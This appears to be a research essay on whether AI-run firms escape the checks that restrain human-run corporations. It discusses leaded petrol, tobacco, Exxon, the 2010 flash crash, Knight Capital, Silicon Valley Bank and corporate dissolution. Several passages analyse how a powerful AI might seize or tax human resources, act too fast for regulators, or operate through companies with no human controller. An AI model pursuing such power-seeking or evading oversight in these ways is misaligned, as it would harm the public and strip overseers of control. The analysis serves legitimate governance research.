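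A ruler who takes half of a country's output bears about half of any damage he does to it. Olson called a stake this large an encompassing interest. Most groups bear far less of the damage they do. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson pointed out that a group earning 1 per cent of national income bears only about 1 per cent of the losses it causes, so it can gain from a policy that costs society almost a hundred times what the group receives. Most companies and their owners have an even smaller share of national income.

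### Lead, tobacco and oil

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922 to stop engines from knocking. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022) recount in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* that the additive soon poisoned workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Five workers died, and four-fifths of those affected had convulsions. Production resumed after a brief pause.

In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the wider harm would be harder to stop. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. In the late 1970s, nearly 80 per cent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, more than ten times today's national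 average. Those children almost certainly included some whose parents were oil executives.

The companies also encouraged doubt. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the oil and lead industries delayed limits on leaded petrol for 50 years. The lead industry blamed workers' careless habits for their poisoning and paid for most of the research into lead's effects on health. American regulators required companies to start removing lead from petrol in 1975, partly because it was poisoning children and partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

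Tobacco harmed some of the families that sold it. R. J. Reynolds Jr., whose father founded the company that makes Camel cigarettes, died of emphysema in 1964, and his son Patrick became a campaigner against smoking. Yet the big American manufacturers had announced in more than 400 newspapers in 1954 that they did not believe their products injured health, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public for decades. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so executives could not directly observe a cigarette causing a death. Executives who believed the evidence could also protect themselves by quitting smoking while they continued to sell cigarettes.

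Some of the people who sold lead and tobacco may honestly have doubted the danger. That excuse is harder to make for Exxon. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares all 16 known forecasts of global warming that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as forecasts by academic and government scientists. In public, the company exaggerated the uncertainties and disparaged climate models.

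Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in lawsuits against the oil industry, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record. An ExxonMobil spokesman quoted in *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* replied that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. His reply is compatible with the forecasts and means that Exxon's managers had the same warning as everyone else.

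Exxon's managers still had only a small personal stake in the climate. In 1982 a briefing on the greenhouse effect circulated widely among them, and a manager who was 55 then would be 99 now. Much of the damage will fall on people in distant countries or people not yet born. If Exxon had sold less oil, its rivals would probably have sold more, so its managers could have made the world only very slightly cooler for their own grandchildren.

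### How delay, doubt and numbers weaken the stake

A rough calculation brings these cases together. Suppose a company's plan will do total harm *H*, spread evenly over *N* people, in *t* years' time. A manager who thinks only of herself comes out ahead if her personal gain is greater than

p × H ÷ (N × (1 + r)ᵗ),

where *p* is the probability that she gives to the harm and *r* is the yearly rate at which she discounts the future. If the plan does $10 billion of harm to 10 million people, each of them loses $1,000. A manager who is certain of the harm and expects it at once will still favour the plan if her bonus exceeds $1,000. If she thinks the harm has a 50 per cent chance of happening, expects it in 30 years and discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, a bonus of $116 is enough. If she can move away or give up smoking, she may need no compensation at all.

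Limited liability weakens the stake further, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose the mortgage lender's shareholders have put in $20 million, and a new kind of loan has a 90 per cent chance of earning $5 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $200 million. The loan loses $15.5 million on average, but the shareholders gain $2.5 million on average, because the lender's creditors bear $180 million of the $200 million loss.

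If a firm's plan would kill everyone within a week, its owners and staff would each bear the full harm, too soon to discount it, and any bonus would be worthless to them. The difference between this kind of harm and harm that is slow and widely shared may help explain why governments have let carbon emissions grow for decades, while none has used nuclear weapons against a state that could retaliate with its own.

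Owners and staff have a stake in the world, which strongly restrains them from causing sudden, total harm that they expect. It restrains them less when they think such harm is unlikely, and barely at all when the harm is slow and shared by millions. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on to build much more powerful systems. These leaders may think that the risk is small, that their rivals would build such systems anyway, or that the benefits justify the risk.

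### AI staff and human owners

AI systems need electricity and chips, and contracts with people for as long as people supply these, but not food or clean air. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, imagines them running on geothermal power in an airless bunker. For now, a disaster that stopped people from running power stations and chip factories would stop AI systems too. This dependence gives an AI system a reason to avoid such a disaster only if it has goals that a shutdown would frustrate, and the reason will weaken as machines take over the power stations and factories.

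At degree 1 the mortgage lender's owners and staff have the same stake as before, and at degree 2 fewer employees share it. Suppose that at degree 3 the AI managers lend so freely that local house prices double and then collapse. Human managers with homes in the area would have had a reason to worry, but AI managers own no homes. The directors and shareholders may own some, but they cannot act on the danger if they don't know about it, and Patel expected shareholders of automated firms to know almost nothing about what the managers were doing. Exxon's managers, by contrast, received the forecasts. At degree 4, even people who learned of the danger could do nothing about it from inside the firm.

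Developers might make up for the missing stake by training AI managers to care about the people a firm affects. An AI manager that gave full weight to everyone's losses would count the whole $10 billion in the calculation above, where a selfish human counts $1,000. It would protect the public from slow harm far better than Exxon's managers did. But that protection would depend on the training succeeding, whereas a shared stake restrains even people with bad values.

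### When a powerful AI would spare people

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies Olson's argument to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. This is the model of an acquisitive superintelligence described earlier. The AI wants zinc for its paperclips, people own the zinc, and in the monopoly version they can neither punish the AI nor escape from it. If it seizes everything, it gets *S* in the first year and a smaller amount, *s*, in each later year, because people then have little reason to produce. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* every year. Taxing is at least as good as seizing if

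δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s),

where *δ* is how much the AI values next year's zinc compared with this year's. If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, the AI taxes people as long as *δ* is at least 0.74.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be this patient because a digital system has no natural lifespan. Some researchers want to give AI systems short-term preferences so that they will not resist being switched off, but Thompson warns that this could lead a powerful AI to steal from people rather than tax them. Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to steal. If people refuse to produce more than they need to live on, there is little to take, so a moderately patient AI does better by paying them in advance. An AI that spares people may still treat them badly, and Thompson accepts that the argument for taxation also fits a slave-owner who keeps slaves healthy enough to work.

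But suppose the AI could seize the mines and run them with its own machines, getting *M* a year. If *M* is at least as large as *T*, the AI gets more by seizing them, no matter how patient it is, because seizure brings in more in the first year and no less in any later year.

Thompson answers with the economists' principle of comparative advantage. An AI that is better than people at everything, including mining, may still leave mining to them and use its computers for harder problems. But workers also use up land, food and energy. Tractors made many horses worth less than they cost to keep, even though the horses could still work, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if AI can do all his work better and for less than it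 costs him to eat.

Thompson thinks an AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to rob them. It might still pollute their surroundings, and Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

### Whether owning capital would protect people

People whose labour has no value might still live on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can fully replace workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. Ownership would protect only some people, since 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

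Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people would remain the main owners. Like Duvenaud, Millidge cites the landed aristocracy, which found it hard to identify and invest in the new firms of the Industrial Revolution. Managers also usually know more about a firm than its owners do, and AI managers would widen this gap. If AI systems can own property and capture 1 per cent of people's share of the economy in each round of investment, people keep 0.99ⁿ of that share after *n* rounds. They would have half their original share after about 69 rounds, or after about 14 if the AI systems captured 5 per cent each time. Millidge thinks people might still become much richer, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy can gain value every year.

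In replies on LessWrong, one reader disputed the essay's history, saying that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another answered that this overlooks the many noble families that lost everything. A third raised a better objection, that if developers solve alignment, people's own AI systems will be as capable as any others and will invest loyally on their behalf, so people could keep most of their capital. This would deal with both the leakage and the ignorance of owners, as long as governments and other AI systems kept respecting people's property.

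Mowshowitz sees no good reason to assume that they would. Borretti argues that governments have respected property partly because owners and workers who fear confiscation stop investing and working. Obedient AI systems would keep working for whoever took over the company. In a war, a government could therefore seize every AI-run factory without losing any production, and the former owners would have no army or labour with which to resist.

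Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, proposes giving AI systems property so that they have a stake in the law. An AI that helped to rob people would have to fear being robbed next by other AIs. For example, the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take Alaska's property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would then seem safe. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also propose property rights for AI, but they expect AIs to want human labour. Assadi says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that his version would work even if people only lived off their property.

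Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI becomes far stronger than everyone else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights to settle their dealings. Mowshowitz expects AIs to protect one another's property while taking people's, as powerful groups have often done to weaker, wealthy groups. Assadi replies that AIs will differ from one another and work alongside people in mixed organizations, so they may not see all humans as a natural target.

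Assadi's proposal could work only for AI systems with goals of their own, because a perfectly obedient system would not care whether it lost its property. The proposal also addresses theft more directly than slow harm. Leaded petrol, for example, poisoned children without taking anyone's property. An AI that owned shares in the company selling it would have received dividends without being poisoned itself.

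## The speed of organizations and of courts, regulators and legislatures

When a firm's owners and staff have no reason to oppose a harmful plan, courts and regulators may still stop it if they find out in time. Human-run organizations usually move slowly enough to give courts and regulators some time. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why corporations can be controlled, since even governments can sometimes keep up with them.

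A government that needs years to respond cannot stop a harm that is complete within a day, but having more time does not guarantee that it will act promptly. American regulators had half a century to deal with leaded petrol before they made companies start removing the lead.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one decision takes, and throughput is how much work gets done in a given time. Miles illustrates the difference with two ways of sending a large file. A dial-up connection has low latency, because the first part of the file arrives almost immediately, but it also has low throughput. A disk sent by post takes days to arrive but can hold a vast amount of data. A one-terabyte disk that spends two days in the post carries an average of 46 million bits a second. A 56-kilobit modem would need about four and a half years to send the same data.

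Miles compares companies to the posted disk. Companies complete huge amounts of work but react slowly, and hiring more people only increases the amount of work they can do. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers faster than one by taking a hundred each. But they can't divide up the minutes of a simulation in the same way, because each minute has to be worked out before the next.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If workers have to do a share *s* of a job in sequence but can divide the rest equally among *n* people, the job takes

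s + (1 − s) ÷ n

of the time that one person would need. If *s* is 0.2, ten people need 28 per cent of the time and a thousand people need just over 20 per cent. When the mortgage lender changes its lending rules, for example, analysts prepare the figures, the head of credit drafts the rules, lawyers check them and the board approves them. Doubling the staff of every department would hardly speed this up. Arbital concludes that corporations have no basic speed advantage over the people in them.

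AI systems can speed up each step as well as divide the work. OpenAI's 10,000 agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, while many boards need more notice than that to hold a meeting. At degree 3, AI analysts, managers and lawyers might complete the lender's whole sequence in minutes.

### How long the overseers take

In the year to 30 June 2026, the median time from filing to trial in American federal civil cases was 33.7 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). In the District of Columbia it was 66.4 months. The median for all civil cases, including those that never reached trial, was 6.9 months. Only 1,462 of the 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 ended during a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* (2025). Most cases end much sooner because the parties settle or a judge dismisses the claim,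 but a firm that profits from delay has little reason to settle early.

Regulations take about as long. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined a small, unrepresentative sample of 16 rules. Agencies took about four years on average to complete them, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. *Public Citizen*, a Safety+Health article on a count by the campaign group of that name, gives an average of 2.4 years for rules with large economic effects, and 3.8 years for those completed in 2016. A rule on silica dust, which damages workers' lungs, took more than 19 years.

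Consultation takes up some of this time. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules took 4.4 years when agencies asked for opinions before proposing them, twice as long as when they did not.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. It did not generally apply until 2 August 2026. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out 19 months later. Legislators had to add those rules before they passed the law.

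Lawmakers can move faster when a deadline is close. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025 and that Parliament and the Council adopted them in July 2026. But among other changes, the amendments gave companies more time by delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, until 2 December 2027. An AI underwriter in Europe will therefore have had more than six and a half years between the Act's original proposal and the date these rules apply.

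The table compares these delays with the number of decisions a firm could make in the meantime, working day and night.

| Process | Length | Decisions at one a week | Decisions at one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year rulemaking | 24 months | 104 | 17,500 |
| US civil case, filing to trial | 33.7 months | 147 | 24,600 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to general application | 63 months | 276 | 46,300 |

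The number of decisions exaggerates the problem if the firm makes the same decision every time, but it matters more when each decision responds to the last one. Suppose a regulator proposes to ban a misleading fee. A lender that reviews its fees once a year may still be charging that fee when the ban takes effect, but one that reviews them every hour could have replaced it with hundreds of variants that the ban doesn't cover. Legislators can partly avoid this by writing general laws. Since 1938, American law has prohibited "unfair or deceptive" business practices of any kind. This covers fees that nobody has invented yet, although someone still has to notice each new fee and prove that it is unfair.

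### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial firms handed some of their decisions to fast software long before AI systems could do office work. On 6 May 2010, when investors in American markets were already nervous about European debt, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, put their value at more than $4 billion. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same investor had once taken over five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand.

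The program set its selling pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. As volume rose, the program sold even faster, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value.

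At 28 seconds past 2.45 pm, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices then steadied and began to recover, although the investor's program kept selling until 2.51. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. It also testified that share prices kept falling after the pause because the stock market had no such device. CME Group was praising its own product, but the timing of the price movements supports its account.

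Nobody in government had time to act during the crash. Older circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, did not trigger because the fall was not broad enough, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. The exchanges cancelled some trades afterwards. A preliminary staff report, mentioned in *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro* (Gensler and Schapiro, 2010), came out 12 days after the crash, and the full report took almost five months.

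The first remedy came quickly, on 10 June, when the SEC approved a pause in trading for any large company's shares that moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could set off this pause, so in 2012 the SEC approved a better system, which prevents trades outside a band of acceptable prices. Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers* (2012) gives its planned starting date as 4 February 2013, nearly three years after the crash, which had lasted minutes.

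The SEC also tightened the market-wide circuit breakers. As the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains, trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent, except near closing time. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. These circuit breakers halted the market four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

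Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, installed new software in the last days of July 2012. A technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers, so that server still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August the old program began sending orders to the market without checking whether the customer orders behind them had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the firm's loss at more than $460 million.

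Knight's employees had a chance to prevent the loss. In the hour and a half before the market opened, a computer sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty program, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the old program on those servers too. The losses stopped growing only when Knight stopped sending orders.

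The SEC had already adopted a rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, requiring brokers to have automatic checks to block mistaken orders before they reached the market. Knight had reviewed its systems and wrongly concluded that it complied. The rule came early enough to have prevented the loss, but the SEC did not enforce it against Knight until October 2013, more than a year afterwards. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

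### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

People can also act too fast for regulators without trading software. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed to raise money. Many of its customers were technology start-ups whose investors knew one another, and more than 90 per cent of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, mostly online. By Friday morning they had asked to withdraw another $100 billion. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank, took ten days to withdraw about $17 billion.

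California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday. On Sunday evening the federal government guaranteed all its deposits, and the Federal Reserve offered loans to other banks to keep the panic from spreading. The government dealt with the crisis within about four days of its start, much faster than a lawsuit or a new regulation would have allowed. But government supervisors had known about weaknesses at the bank for more than a year, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

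The Federal Reserve's emergency loan programme closed to new borrowers after a year. Regulators urged banks to prepare to borrow at short notice but did not create a circuit breaker for withdrawals.

None of these three organizations was AI-run. Knight's software was primitive, and the bank's customers were people with phones and laptops. The cases are good evidence that harm can happen faster than official procedures can respond, but weaker evidence about how often AI-run firms would cause such harm. Finance is also unusually fast, because traders and depositors do almost everything by changing numbers in a computer.

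### Slow work, slow customers and slow partners

Most businesses depend on things that AI cannot speed up. Suppose a lender takes 40 days to process a mortgage, with 30 spent on office work and 10 on a surveyor's visit and the borrower's own decisions. By Amdahl's law, even instant office work would make the process only four times as fast. An AI-run carmaker would still need years to build a factory, and people would see it going up.

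But physical work only slows down the plans that require it. The lender can change its interest rates, reject every applicant from a certain town or send threatening letters to all its borrowers without waiting for a surveyor. Customers and business partners may also speed up by using AI. If borrowers' AI agents moved their loans as soon as a better offer appeared, a lender could lose its customers even faster than Silicon Valley Bank did.

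### Emergency powers

Governments can sometimes act within hours or days. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded most planes of that type the next day. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Agencies can also skip the usual consultation in an emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that, between 2013 and 2025, agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without proposing them first. Agencies issued 55 rules this way in response to COVID-19.

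An official can sign an emergency order quickly, but only after someone has recognized the emergency. When a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, regulators let the type keep flying while they investigated. A second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the American authorities grounded the type three days later. The hole in the side of a 737 MAX in 2024 was obvious immediately. A fault in an AI-run lender's decisions might be more like the 2018 crash, because its cause could take months to find, and the lender would keep making decisions in the meantime.

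### Regulators with AI

Regulators could speed up by using AI themselves. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that American agencies are developing tools to sort public comments on proposed rules, and that the Treasury has one that can draft regulatory documents. ProPublica reports that the Transportation Department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to use Google's Gemini to draft a rule in 20 minutes and have it ready for White House review within 30 days. He told colleagues that the rules needed only to be "good enough."

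Some of the department's staff were alarmed, because mistakes in its rules could cause injuries and deaths. Even an excellent draft is usually open to public comment for a month or two, and a major rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication. A firm that makes a decision every hour makes 1,440 decisions in those 60 days. An agency could shorten the comment period, but people affected by a rule would then have less time to point out what is wrong with it.

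AI seems more useful for noticing problems than for writing rules. A regulator's AI system could read every loan decision on the day the lender made it, which no team of human inspectors could do, and alert an official to a suspicious pattern. This would deal with the kind of delay that let the 737 MAX keep flying, provided that the lender had to share its data and the regulator's system did not miss the same problems as the lender's.

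If officials let the system act on its own findings, it could keep pace with the firm, but people would then supervise neither side closely. Justin Ubert, a federal transport official, predicted at a conference that people would eventually have only an oversight role, monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions".

### Approval before action

A firm's speed gives it no advantage over a regulator whose permission it needs. Even if a drug company could invent a thousand medicines in an afternoon, it would need the Food and Drug Administration's approval for each one before selling it in the United States. Legislators could likewise require the lender to get approval for every new type of loan.

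Requiring approval works well for a small number of important decisions. If the lender needed approval for everything, either it would be as slow as its regulator or officials would approve hundreds of requests each morning without reading them. Pre-trade checks avoid both problems because people set a limit in advance and a computer applies it to each order almost instantly. The Chicago exchange's pause worked in the same way. Slow institutions can control fast ones if they set the limits early enough.

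An automatic limit works only if there is something to measure and a place to apply it. Share prices are easy to measure, and orders for E-Minis had to pass through one exchange that could stop them all. A numerical limit on deceiving borrowers is much harder to write, and the lender's letters and phone calls do not pass through a similar body that could stop them. The firm must also install the limit, which Knight did not do.

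### Harm that leaves no time for correction

The flash crash, Knight's loss and the bank run mostly cost people money, which can be paid back. Exchanges cancelled trades, and the government protected depositors. Suppose the lender overcharges its borrowers by $10,000 a day, the borrowers notice after three months, and a court rules against the lender 33.7 months later. The borrowers will have lost about $11 million by then, but the court can order the lender to repay them with interest.

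Delay does far more damage when harm spreads by itself. If harm accumulates at a constant rate, authorities that respond twice as fast halve it. But a computer worm that starts on one machine and doubles its reach every day will be on about a million machines after 20 days and only about a thousand after 10, so responding twice as fast prevents 99.9 per cent of the damage. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many people had not installed it.

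No court can reverse a death, recall a missile or make a published recipe for a weapon secret again. An AI-run army that misread a radar signal could start a war before its defence minister could intervene. A coup is even harder to correct, because the people who seize power can dismiss the judges who would have ruled against them. A government has to rely on limits set in advance to prevent such harms, so it has to foresee them. Slammer's victims had six months' warning of the exact flaw, and Knight's managers had a rule that described their problem, but the first serious accident at an AI-run organization may come without such a warning or rule.

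## The power of states to charter, regulate and dissolve corporations

A court that is too slow to prevent a harm can still punish the company that caused it, and can sometimes dissolve the company. States have this power partly because companies exist only with their permission. In 1819 the American chief justice John Marshall described a corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) uses Marshall's phrase to illustrate the view that the state creates the company. Some legal theorists think a company is only shorthand for agreements among its members, and others think it has a reality of its own. Chesterman notes that, in practice, only a state can make a company a legal person.

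### What a company gets from the state

When the founders of the mortgage lender register it as a company, it becomes a separate person in law. It owns its loans and bank accounts, and a shareholder's creditors cannot take them. Its shareholders have limited liability. It also has perpetual succession, which means it continues when its owners and directors die or leave.

Kings and legislatures used to grant charters one at a time and could refuse them. Today founders in most countries fill in a form and pay a fee, so refusal is rarely a useful check. Governments can still revoke charters. In Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819), the US Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not rewrite the college's charter, but states responded by reserving the right to change or cancel later charters.

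### From fines to dissolution

Most sanctions leave the company in existence. A state can fine it, convict it of a crime, or put it into receivership, in which an outsider takes over from the managers. The state can also break up a company that has become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911.

Withdrawing a licence is often the fastest way for a state to stop a corporation. On 4 August 2009 the Federal Housing Administration suspended Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, from making loans that the agency insured. The company stopped lending the next day and filed for bankruptcy within three weeks. Its chairman, Lee Farkas, had led a fraud of more than $2.9 billion, and in 2011 a judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

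Revoking a charter takes longer. If the mortgage lender were a Delaware company that had systematically cheated its borrowers, the procedure would be roughly as follows.

1. Delaware's attorney general files a complaint in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, alleging that the lender has abused its corporate powers.
2. Both sides present evidence, and a judge decides whether the abuse is serious enough to justify ending the company.
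3. If it is, the judge revokes the charter. The lender may not make new loans, but it continues to exist for three years so that it can finish its lawsuits and wind up its business.
4. A receiver takes control of the lender's records, bank accounts and loans. Borrowers still owe what they legitimately borrowed, so the receiver can sell their loans to other lenders.
5. The receiver pays the lender's debts, including compensation to borrowers who win their claims. Shareholders get whatever is left.

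Judges are reluctant to dissolve a corporation. In 2020 New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association because its executives had misused its money. The judge threw out that part of the case in 2022, since milder remedies were available.

### Arthur Andersen and the companies that survived

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, and its staff destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, prosecutors twice suggested an agreement that would have spared Andersen a guilty plea, but the firm insisted on being cleared completely. The indictment is dated 7 March 2002, and a jury convicted the firm after a six-week trial (Brickey 2003). Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August. About 28,000 people lost their jobs in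 the United States alone, according to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

Arthur Andersen's fine was only $500,000. The firm collapsed because an auditor's business depends on its reputation, and many clients had left before the trial began. After the conviction, it also lost the right to audit public companies, which was its main work.

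Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, traced public companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found that none failed because of the conviction. Many prosecutors and lawyers had concluded that a conviction could put a company out of business. An early draft of the study covered 51 companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Of these, 36 were still trading unchanged, 11 had merged or found a buyer on good terms, and four had failed for other reasons. Business Standard puts the sample at 54, with the same result.

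Markoff's finding shows that conviction is not usually fatal to a company. But prosecutors chose which companies to try to convict, and they may have avoided the fragile ones. Even if they had chosen at random, finding no failures among 54 companies would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 per cent. Markoff accepts that conviction can endanger a company if it threatens its core business, as it did Andersen's.

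Prosecutors often prefer a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they drop the charges if the company pays a penalty, changes its practices and commits no further offenses for an agreed period. De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) cite a 2014 count of more than 300 such agreements since 2000, over half of them from 2010 or later. The bank HSBC got one in 2012 after failing to stop drug cartels from laundering money through it. The following year the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made it difficult to prosecute them.

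Markoff argues that these agreements have failed to stop companies from reoffending, and that a plea bargain can impose the same reforms. Alexander and Arlen (2018), in *Does Conviction Matter?*, see an advantage in the agreements because they let many agencies reserve exclusion from public business for companies that pose a continuing risk. *Crime and Punishment* notes that it is unclear whether companies behave better after these agreements or after plea bargains.

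### Capture and the choice of jurisdiction

Companies also influence the governments that are supposed to control them. Ramirez's *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability* quotes an old complaint that companies were "artificial beings who bid fair soon to be the masters of their creator". The modern term is regulatory capture, which means officials come to serve the industry they regulate, perhaps because it finances their campaigns, later employs them or supplies most of their information.

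In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a safety law for the largest AI models. He said that Congress and the president had not passed similar laws because many of them were "captive to special interests", as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Pritzker is a political opponent of President Trump, and politicians can have other reasons to oppose regulation, but AI investors and executives have given large sums to political groups that want lighter rules.

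Regulatory capture is incomplete. American states have acted even though Trump warned them not to regulate AI. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026.

A company can also choose which state's company law governs it, because it can incorporate almost anywhere, do business elsewhere, and remain under the law of the place that chartered it (LoPucki 2018, *Algorithmic Entities*). Chartering brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005, so the state has good reason to keep companies happy. In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and Tesla moved its charter to Texas. The next year Delaware changed its law to give controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits.

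LoPucki seems to go too far in expecting that competition among states to sell charters will leave no meaningful regulation, since a lender with a Nevada charter still needs California's permission to lend to Californians. LoPucki is more convincing about secrecy, because the state that grants the charter decides what the founders must reveal about who controls the company.

### What the sanctions require

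Each sanction depends on facts that courts usually take for granted. A fine requires assets, a prison sentence requires a person, and an order to shut down a computer system requires that someone can reach the computers.

| Requirement | AI-run firm at degree 3 | AI-run firm at degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A defendant the court can identify | The company, and the people who own it | Perhaps only companies that own one another |
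| Assets the state can seize | Loans, bank accounts and computing contracts | The same, unless AI systems have moved them abroad |
| Officers who fear prison | Human directors, who may not have known about the offence | None |
| Records | Potentially a log of every decision | The same, but no insider to explain or dispute them |
| Servers within reach | Usually at a cloud company that obeys court orders | Perhaps in several countries at once |

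The law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to create a company that no human owns or controls. A founder sets up two companies, puts the same software in charge of both, makes each the only member of the other, and withdraws. LoPucki tested a related possibility by registering BA 230 Corporation in Delaware. State officials accepted its certificate, under which it had no board and another company would manage it. Their acceptance doesn't prove that a court would uphold the arrangement, and other lawyers dispute parts of Bayern's reading of the law.

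A court may not discover that a company has no human controller. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, as *How to Count AIs* notes.

The loss of officers who fear prison matters most, because fines cannot always replace them. If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it when

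p × F > G,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the offence. Suppose the lender has $20 million of its own and could make another $15 million by fraud. If the chance of punishment is one in three, the fine must exceed $45 million, but the lender would have only $35 million to pay it with. Losing everything one time in three costs $11.7 million on average, so the fraud still pays. A human manager might nevertheless refuse to risk a sentence like Farkas's. An AI manager has no such reason to hold back.

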